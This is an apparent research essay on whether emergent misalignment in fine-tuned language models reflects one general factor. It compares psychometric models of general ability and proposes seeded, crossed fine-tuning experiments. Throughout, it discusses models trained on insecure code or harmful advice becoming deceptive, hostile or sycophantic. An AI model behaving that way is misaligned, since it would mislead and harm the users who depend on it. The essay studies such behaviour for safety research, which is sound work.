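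Suppose four companies put 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of effort into making their models honest, and the same amounts into making them refuse harmful requests. Each model's score on a trait equals the effort put into that trait. Across the four models, honesty and refusal have a correlation of 1, because the companies that work harder on one trait also work harder on the other. If the first company then puts 3 more units into honesty alone, its model's honesty score rises from 1 to 4 and its refusal score stays at 1.

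Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility, and their rankings are consistent with it. Anthropic's three models came first, second and fourth, and Mistral's three came last. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41. Models from one company share data, methods and priorities, so the 24 models from nine companies are in some respects closer to nine independent observations than to 24.

Comparing released models can also hide a real connection between behaviours. If training a model to be helpful makes it more sycophantic, a company that notices may train against sycophancy, and the released model would then show no sign of the connection.

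The results for deception are a reason to take this distinction seriously. Among released models, the two main deception measures had loadings above 0.95, which made them some of the best indicators of general alignment. In EMERGE, deception fitted the common pattern worst. This may be entirely because the two benchmarks define deception differently. But the two patterns need not match, because one reflects how companies differ and the other reflects what harmful data do to a model. Researchers can learn whether changing one trait changes another only by changing the first, as Hunter and colleagues did.

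### Spearman's general factor

The idea of a general factor comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman. In his 1904 paper *General Intelligence*, he compared pupils' ranks in school subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell musical notes apart. All the measures were positively correlated, and the correlations formed what he called a hierarchy, in which the subjects kept nearly the same order whichever other measure they were ranked by their correlation with.

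A single factor would produce this pattern. If measure i has a loading of lᵢ on the factor, and everything else that affects it is unrelated to the other measures, then

rᵢⱼ = lᵢlⱼ

The correlations of two measures with any third one should therefore have the same ratio, lᵢ/lⱼ, whatever the third measure is. Spearman's figures for classics and French come fairly close:

| | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
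|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with classics | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Correlation with French | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Ratio | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities are correlated because they all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets leave open whether the factor is one thing, and he left its nature to later work.

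He also found that closely related subjects shared something extra. His two measures of Latin and two of French correlated at 0.59 on average between the languages, but at 0.66 within Latin and 0.71 within French. After correcting for the imperfect correlations within each language, he estimated that what the Latin measures shared overlapped by 74% with what the French measures shared. The remaining 26% belonged to each language separately, so his results already described a general factor with more specific parts.

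### Thomson's dice

Godfrey Thomson accepted the correlations but denied that they required a general factor. Spearman had argued that without one, tests would form separate clusters, with high correlations inside each cluster and low ones elsewhere. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that this holds only if the clusters don't overlap. They do overlap if, for example, one cause affects tests A, B and C and another affects C, D and E.

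He demonstrated the point with dice. Each "test" was the total of a certain set of dice, and some dice counted towards more than one test. If two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and share c of them, their correlation is

c / √(n₁n₂)

One of his tests used 20 dice and another used 21, with 5 in common, so their correlation was 5/√420, or 0.244. He designed ten tests from 145 dice. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test and 36 towards several, but none counted towards more than five.

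The resulting correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a second design with a true general factor, in which 19 dice counted towards every test. Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to tell the two designs apart. He and his students then threw the dice to simulate a class of 36 pupils. The results averaged 1.04 on Spearman's criterion, where 1 indicates a perfect hierarchy. The sample of language models was smaller than this simulated class, with 24 models.

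Thomson had shown that the test couldn't distinguish a general factor from overlapping groups, and he wrote that the existence of general ability remained an open question.

### Correlations from thousands of small causes

Spearman replied that the dice were prearranged. Thomson granted that the design was not random, but then developed a version in which it was. In this sampling model, the mind contains many small independent causes, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), a critical history of the dispute, sets out the mathematics.

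Suppose there are N causes, each with a variance of 1, and trait i includes each cause with probability pᵢ. If a trait's score is the sum of the causes it includes, its variance is about pᵢN. Traits i and j share about pᵢpⱼN causes, which is their covariance. Their correlation is therefore

rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

Four traits with probabilities of 0.64, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.25 would have these correlations:

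| | Trait 1 | Trait 2 | Trait 3 | Trait 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Trait 2 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Trait 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Trait 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1 |

A single factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the square roots of the probabilities, fits every entry exactly. For example, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The table also passes the test Spearman later used, which requires the products of opposite pairs to be equal. Here 0.48 × 0.35, 0.56 × 0.30 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. The first principal component accounts for 57% of the variance, close to the 60.2% for released models.

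Yet no single cause is responsible for the correlations. Most of the causes that any two traits share do not affect both of the others. With 10,000 causes, for example, traits 1 and 2 share about 2,304, but only about 282 affect all four traits. Removing all 282 would lower the six correlations by only 0.02 to 0.07, so they are not a hidden general factor either.

Dangerous advice, deception and hostility might likewise each depend on a different but overlapping set of learned habits and internal features. The ten features that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, which had partly different effects, are compatible with this. If so, a general factor would be a fair summary of the models' scores, but developers would have no single cause to remove.

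Tredoux argues that Thomson's model still includes general ability. He reasons that any bond can contribute to any test, so the pool of bonds is general ability divided into parts, and each test's probability of drawing on a bond is effectively a factor loading. He also objects that chance explains less than Thomson claimed, since the correlations depend on probabilities that the model assumes.

This is a fair objection to the claim that one-factor correlations arise from chance alone. The model assumes a common pool, and if deception and hostility drew on separate pools, they would be uncorrelated. But a pool of 10,000 independent pieces still differs from a single quantity, because changing a few hundred pieces could affect some traits much more than others, which isn't possible with a single quantity and fixed loadings.

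Evidence other than correlations has also counted against the sampling model of human intelligence. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck noted that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although they should draw on few bonds. Some tests that seem unrelated are strongly correlated, while forward and backward recall of digits are only modestly correlated. Brain damage can also cause specific impairments, whereas the model seems to predict general ones. This evidence comes from people, so it doesn't settle whether the sampling model fits language models.

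Correlations alone can't show which of the two models is right. *Measuring mental capacity* compares modern versions of them and concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of research notes, reaches the same conclusion about correlations and tentatively suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead.

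### Mutualism

A general factor can also appear because traits help one another to develop. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed this for human abilities. Better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child to learn better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They call the idea mutualism, after species that benefit from each other's presence, and adapted their equations from ecology:

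dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it receives from the rest.

van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities. They drew each person's 16 limits independently, so being lucky in one said nothing about the others, and set every Mᵢⱼ to 0.05. The final abilities nevertheless had correlations of about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well.

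Solving the equations for these values shows why:

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 ΣK) / 1.05

where ΣK is the sum of all 16 limits. Every ability contains the same sum, so all of them are correlated. The formula gives a correlation of 0.51.

That sum isn't a separate cause, though it could be mistaken for the general factor. One person may have a high total because of an excellent memory, another because of a gift for language, and a third because nothing is especially weak. Van der Maas and colleagues compared this with a simulation of a conventional general factor, in which the limits were correlated and the abilities didn't help one another. The correlations and eigenvalues were nearly the same. They note that the two kinds of model are mathematically equivalent in some cases, including when the abilities all help one another equally and the loadings are equal.

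More complicated patterns don't require a common cause either. When the researchers made abilities help others in their own group more (0.08) than those in other groups (0.02), the data needed four correlated factors. A general factor with more specific parts also fitted the data well. So finding this structure in misaligned behaviours wouldn't show that a general tendency to misbehave was causing them.

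In a language model, mutualism would mean that learning one bad behaviour makes another easier to learn. For example, a model that had learned to flatter users might pick up lying more quickly, because lies are often flattering. This would happen during training, but Petrova and Burden tested finished models, and the EMERGE profiles compare models only before and after fine-tuning. Neither can show whether one behaviour made another easier to learn.

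van der Maas and colleagues separate two meanings of *g*. Psychometric *g* is a summary of positive correlations, and they regard it as well established. Psychological *g* is a quantity in the mind that causes those correlations, and they regard it as much more doubtful. In a later paper, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, connect the problem to an old division in psychology between research on mental mechanisms and research on how individuals differ. Petrova and Burden's result belongs to the second kind of research, and the hypothesis of one dominant direction to the first.

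### The dark factor of personality

The closest human parallel to a general factor of misalignment is the dark factor of personality, or D, which Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed in 2018 as the common core of socially harmful traits. *Dark Factor of Personality*, a later paper, describes what these traits share as harming others in pursuit of one's own goals. The original research covered nine traits: egoism, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral disengagement, psychological entitlement, psychopathy, sadism, self-interest and spitefulness.

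The main statistical evidence comes from a bifactor model, in which each questionnaire item can depend on a general factor and also on a factor for its own trait. The theory needs both because people high in D differ in how they regard the harm they cause. They may hardly notice it, which is more typical of psychopathy, notice it and not care, as in Machiavellianism, or enjoy it, as in sadism. If misaligned models followed this pattern, they would share a willingness to harm users but differ in how they did it and perhaps in what prompted it.

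Critics question whether D is new. *Welcome to the Jangle* compares it with antagonism, the low end of agreeableness in the standard five-factor model of personality. The title refers to the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. In samples of 365 and 600 people, D and antagonism correlated at 0.69 and 0.65. Measurement error lowers raw correlations, so values of this size are compatible with D and antagonism being either the same trait or different ones. Estimates corrected for this error have put D's correlation with agreeableness as high as 0.90 in magnitude. Other researchers see the dark traits mainly as a lack of honesty and humility, while D's proponents maintain that it is distinct from both that and antagonism.

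A general factor of misalignment faces the same problem. Its correlation with capability among released models is 0.72, slightly higher than the raw correlations between D and antagonism. Within fine-tuned models, it might mostly reflect movement away from the default assistant character that Lu and colleagues described. Researchers would have to measure these alternatives in the same models and check whether the factor still predicted anything after controlling for them, because finding the factor again in more models wouldn't rule them out.

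People's dark traits can also be described without a general factor. Lulla and colleagues studied 318 people and drew a network of direct links between traits and measures of empathy, without assuming a single cause behind them all. The measure that best connected the three dark traits was affective dissonance, such as feeling pleasure at someone else's pain. We can't tell from a single survey whether affective dissonance is a common cause of the traits, a result of them, or one of several things that reinforce each other.

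## What a decisive multi-trait measurement would have to show

None of the studies described so far can distinguish between the four hypotheses. EMERGE comes closest, but it has only one training run for each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset, so it can't separate a dataset's effect on a particular model from chance. Repeating every combination with five random seeds would take 13 × 8 × 5 = 520 fine-tunes, enough to test whether different datasets produce different profiles or only different severities.

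The choice of training seed can change results a lot. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports results for 11 open models, each trained on insecure code with two seeds. Two models became measurably less aligned than their secure-code counterparts with both seeds, three with only one seed, and six with neither. The pairs of runs imply a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.5 points on the alignment score, which is larger than the average effect in five of the 11 models.

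### The crossed design

Each harmful fine-tune needs a matched control, trained with the same seed on good answers to the same prompts, which brings the total to 1,040 fine-tunes. The behaviour profile is the difference between the two models. This removes the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, which Kaplan found could account for most of the change in a trait reading.

For any one trait, researchers can then split each score into five parts:

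score = overall average + model effect + dataset effect + interaction + noise

The interaction between dataset and model covers cases such as a dataset that makes Llama deceptive but not Gemma. Researchers train every model on every dataset, so a dataset can't look especially harmful just because they tried it only on a susceptible model.

| What to estimate | What to compare | Fine-tunes in each average |
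|---|---|---|
| Model susceptibility | 8 model averages | 65 |
| Dataset-specific shape | 13 dataset averages | 40 |
| Interaction | 104 averages, one per combination | 5 |
| Noise | Seeds within each combination | 1 |

Each part has its own covariance between traits, and so its own participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* similarly calculates the ratio within groups, between groups and for the pooled data, and notes that the pooled ratio is not the sum of the other two. Suppose models differ along one pattern of traits with a variance of 9, and datasets differ along two other patterns with a variance of 1 each. The pooled ratio is 11²/83, or about 1.46, which looks nearly one-dimensional, but the ratio for the datasets alone is 2. The debate about emergent misalignment mostly concerns the ratio for datasets.

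Adding models would help more than adding seeds. If the standard deviation on some trait is 0.10 across seeds and 0.15 for the interaction between model and dataset, then with 8 models and 5 seeds per model, the standard error of a dataset's average is √(0.15²/8 + 0.10²/40), or 0.055. Doubling the seeds per model lowers it only to 0.054, while doubling the models lowers it to 0.039. The models should also come from as many families as possible, since related models may respond to a dataset in the same way.

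### Comparing profiles at equal severity

If there is one dominant direction, two datasets that make the same model equally misaligned should give it the same profile across traits. To test this, researchers could save checkpoints throughout training and, for each dataset, choose one where the average rise across all traits is, say, 0.2. If profiles from different datasets differ more than profiles from different seeds on the same dataset, misalignment has more than one dimension.

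Comparing profiles of equal severity is better than dividing each profile by its severity, because traits may respond nonlinearly. In the earlier toy example, the profile's shape changed with the size of the push, but equal pushes always gave the same profile. With severity matched, the nonlinear response therefore wouldn't look like a second cause.

Researchers should match checkpoints on one half of the test questions and compare profiles on the other half. Otherwise, a model whose deception score is high by chance would tend to be matched with models whose other scores are genuinely higher, and the profiles would seem to differ. Models that barely change, such as Qwen3.8 27B in EMERGE, have no measurable profile and so can't contribute to this test.

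The matching also has to use behaviour rather than changes in the adapter's weights, because the turns that Rao and colleagues saw in the weights didn't consistently track misalignment. Their measure compares each adapter vector with the vectors five steps before and after it. It is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed. The measure rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and the swings grew larger in later rounds.

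### Predicting held-out scores

A rank-one table has a useful property: any missing entry follows from three others. If dataset i has no score for trait j, another dataset h and another trait k supply it:

D_ij = D_ik × D_hj / D_hk

Of the made-up fine-tunes from earlier, P scored 0.90 for dangerous advice and 0.60 for deception. Q scored 0.45 for dangerous advice, so the formula predicts a deception score of 0.45 × 0.60/0.90 = 0.30, which matches Q's actual score. For R, the formula predicts a deception score of 0.13, but the actual score was 0.70.

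With real data, researchers would average each dataset's profiles over models and seeds, hide some of the scores, fit rank-one and rank-two patterns to the rest, and compare how well each predicts the hidden scores. EMERGE's rules for excluding in-domain behaviours leave 94 of the 104 combinations of dataset and trait. A rank-one fit to a 13 × 8 table has 20 free parameters and a rank-two fit has 38, so the rank-two fit will always match the scores used for fitting more closely. It should predict the hidden scores better only if the second pattern is real.

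If one direction dominates, the rank-one fit's errors should be no larger than the noise between seeds. If there is a general factor with trait-specific parts, the rank-one fit should do well overall but make some of the same errors when researchers repeat the training with new seeds. If there are several independent mechanisms, fits with two or more patterns should do much better than the rank-one fit.

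This test assumes that traits rise in fixed proportions, so a nonlinear response to a single cause would also produce repeatable errors. Those errors are evidence of a second dimension only if the profiles also differ at equal severity.

### Controlling for similarity to the training data

Similarity between the training data and the test questions could create a common factor without any general tendency to misbehave. If advice datasets closely resemble nearly all the test questions and code datasets resemble them very little, training on advice will raise every trait and training on code will raise none of them by much. The traits will be correlated across datasets, but severity will mostly measure how closely each dataset resembles the test questions.

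To check this, researchers could measure the distance between every test question and every training dataset in the original model, as Li and colleagues did, and see how much of the correlation between traits remains after controlling for it. Suppose dangerous advice and deception have a correlation of 0.7, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with closeness. The remaining correlation is

(0.7 − 0.8²) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.17

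If their correlations with closeness were only 0.4, it would be 0.64. The first result would favour the similarity hypothesis, while the second would leave most of the common factor unexplained.

The hypothesis also predicts that a dataset closer to the deception questions than to the hostility questions will raise deception more than hostility. Replacing the deception questions with ones farther from the dataset should then shrink that difference. If the profile is the same with both sets of questions, distance doesn't determine its shape.

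A poor measure of distance would remove too little of the correlation and make the similarity hypothesis look wrong. Researchers should therefore choose two or three measures in advance and also control for how open-ended each question is. Including some training content in both chat and code form would help, because changing the form changes the data's distance from the questions but not its content.

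### Changing one direction

An intervention is more informative than even a perfectly rank-one table, because Thomson's overlapping causes can produce the same correlations as a single cause. Suppose dangerous advice, deception and hostility have loadings of 3, 2 and 1. If one quantity drives all three linearly, weakening it enough to lower dangerous advice by 0.30 should lower deception by 0.20 and hostility by 0.10. If deception fell by only 0.02, dangerous advice and deception would have at least partly separate causes. If the traits respond nonlinearly to a single quantity, the drops may not be proportional, but the weakened model should have the same profile as a milder fine-tune.

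The intervention must change only one direction, because removing a whole subspace, as Nadaf did, can't show how many dimensions the misalignment has. Researchers should also find the direction using some datasets and test it on models trained on other datasets, preferably ones that raise the traits in different proportions.

A failed intervention is weak evidence against a single dimension, because researchers may have chosen the wrong direction. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the best direction for predicting a behaviour may not be the best one for changing it. A wrong choice of direction is a much less plausible explanation when an intervention strongly affects some traits and has no effect on others. Gupta and colleagues also recommend checking that an intervention changes its target more than closely related behaviours. In a test of whether one direction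 dominates, the related behaviours should include ordinary ones such as humour and formality, which should hardly change.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Profiles at equal severity | Held-out scores | Changing one shared direction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant direction | Differ no more than seeds do | Rank-one errors no larger than seed noise | Moves all traits in proportion to their loadings | Differences between datasets at equal severity that recur with new seeds |
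| General factor with trait-specific parts | Similar, with repeatable differences on some traits | Rank-one fit does well, but some errors recur | Moves the shared part in proportion and leaves the specific parts | No repeatable errors, or no shared part |
| Several independent mechanisms | Depend on the dataset | Fits with two or more patterns do much better | Moves some traits and not others | One direction moves all traits in proportion, whatever the training data |
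| Similarity to the training data | Match if the datasets are equally close to each trait's questions | Errors follow distance | Works best between datasets with similar prompts | Common factor and profile shapes survive control for distance |

Researchers should also decide in advance how large an exception must be to count against the hypothesis of one dominant direction. For example, they might reject the hypothesis if a rank-one fit leaves more than 10% of the repeatable variation between datasets unexplained. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but without one, both sides can claim that the same result supports them.

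If trait profiles differed at equal severity, the differences recurred with new seeds, and distance didn't explain them, then neither one dominant direction nor similarity could fully explain narrow misalignment.

### Unreliable scores and shared judges

Random error makes traits look more independent than they are. A trait's reliability is the correlation between two separate measurements of it on the same models. Random error reduces the correlation between two traits as follows:

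observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation between two traits is 0.9 and their measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.58. The traits share 81% of their variance but appear to share only 34%, so someone might conclude that there are two dimensions when there is nearly one.

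Five seeds would let researchers estimate the reliabilities and correct for them, and averaging results across seeds would reduce the error. If each reliability is the correlation between two seeds, averaging over five raises a reliability of 0.6 to 0.88 and one of 0.7 to 0.92. The observed correlation would then be 0.81 even without the correction.

Random errors by the judge are a smaller problem because they mostly cancel out over many answers. Li and colleagues had two other language models score 1,000 of their answers, and the average rank correlation between judges was 0.60. If the judges' errors are independent, averaging over 20 answers raises reliability from 0.60 to 0.97.

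But averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects all of a judge's scores, and such a bias can make separate traits look like one. Suppose eight traits are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, but the judge's general impression of a model shifts all eight of its scores by the same amount. If that shift is independent of the traits and has a variance of 0.5 across models, the scores for any two traits will have a correlation of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The first principal component will then account for 42% of the variance instead of 12.5%.

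A second language model may not fix this, because it may share the bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that on subjective questions, LLM judges agree with one another more than with people because they share one dominant scoring axis. EMERGE's two judges fit that pattern. Their average kappa was 0.80 with each other, but only about 0.6 for each judge against human labels. The human-labelled sample contains an unusually large share of difficult answers, but when Domingues and colleagues reweighted it to match the normal mix, agreement with people went down.

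Researchers can measure part of the bias by having a different judge score each trait. If two traits are correlated at 0.7 when one judge scores both, but at 0.4 when different judges score them, that judge's bias probably accounts for much of the difference. To find a bias that both judges share, researchers would need people to score a sample of answers for every trait, with different people scoring different traits. They could also use a measure that doesn't need a judge, such as EMERGE's option to compare the probabilities that a model gives to fixed aligned and misaligned answers, although EMERGE's published results don't use this option.

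### Cutoffs, floors and ceilings

The usual measure of misalignment can change a lot even if the answers stay the same. Gupta and colleagues rescored answers from the legal model trained by Kaczér and colleagues. The misalignment rate was 26.9% if an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned. Replacing each score with an average weighted by the judge's probabilities gave 32.7% under both rules. On answers from another model, switching the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.7% to 8.0%, and also counting scores of exactly 30 as misaligned raised it to 12.9%.

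Some conclusions, however, don't depend on the cutoff. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cutoffs between 20 and 40 to 509,453 scored answers. At every cutoff, more than 96% of the effects had the same sign. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of alignment and coherence cutoffs, and the ranking of their eight models hardly changed (average rank correlation 0.984).

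The number of dimensions depends on the ratios between traits, and a cutoff can change those ratios without changing any sign or ranking. Suppose a model's deception answers typically score 35 for alignment and its hostility answers score 60. If fine-tuning lowers both by 10 points, many deception answers but few hostility answers will fall below a cutoff of 30, so a uniform change will look like a change in deception alone. Researchers can reduce this problem by analysing average scores as well as rates.

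Ceilings can create a false second dimension too. If dangerous advice rises twice as fast as deception, a mild fine-tune might produce rates of 50% and 25%, and a stronger one 100% and 50%. A still stronger one can raise deception to 100%, but dangerous advice can't rise any further. The ratio then falls from 2:1 to 1:1, although the cause is the same. Comparing profiles at equal severity avoids this mistake, as long as the checkpoints come from the middle of the range.

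EMERGE's correction for high starting rates also needs care. Gemma 4 31B gave deceptive answers 70% of the time before fine-tuning, so the correction turned a rise of about 12 percentage points into a shift of 0.425. It also multiplied any error by more than three. Domingues and colleagues found almost the same participation ratio without the correction (1.67 instead of 1.63), but that analysis had removed the average differences between datasets. A comparison of datasets should report results with and without the correction.

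### Length, unusual data and loss of ability

Superficial differences between datasets could also look like different kinds of misalignment. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, just 40 safe examples greatly reduced misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

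In Rao and colleagues' experiment, matching answer lengths made misalignment easier to reproduce. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work suggests, but this result better supports the conclusion that the apparent protection against it was brittle. They also used only one base model. Still, if answer length can determine whether a model becomes misaligned, it could plausibly affect which traits change. The 13 datasets should therefore have answers of similar length and the same number of examples, and each control should match its harmful dataset on both.

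Gupta and colleagues' results are a reason to include harmless but unusual data in the design. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 examples of the odd tastes described earlier and, separately, on 200 harmless answers that mentioned things like manure or stool samples. The models gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time respectively, about as often as the model that Kaczér and colleagues trained on insecure code. Training on strange text may therefore be enough to produce a rate of a few per cent, but it couldn't explain rates of 20% or more. Adding both datasets would take another 80 fine-tunes and show whether strange data produces its own profile of traits.

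The same experiments don't show why harmless data had this effect. One possible reason is that the models became less capable. That could create a common factor, since a less capable model may hallucinate more, give in to misleading users more often and misread questions about discrimination. In EMERGE, changes in capability correlated only weakly with these behaviours (at most 0.27 in absolute value). But Ministral 3 14B, whose behaviour changed most, also lost the most capability, 6.7 percentage points. Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much, but its behaviour changed far less, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

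The coherence rule doesn't detect this kind of loss, and it also changes which answers are counted. After fine-tuning, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that were coherent fell 26.5 percentage points, and the remaining answers may not be typical. A simple check would be to add capability to the table as a ninth trait. If it fits the rank-one pattern as well as the eight misaligned behaviours do, the common factor isn't specific to misalignment.
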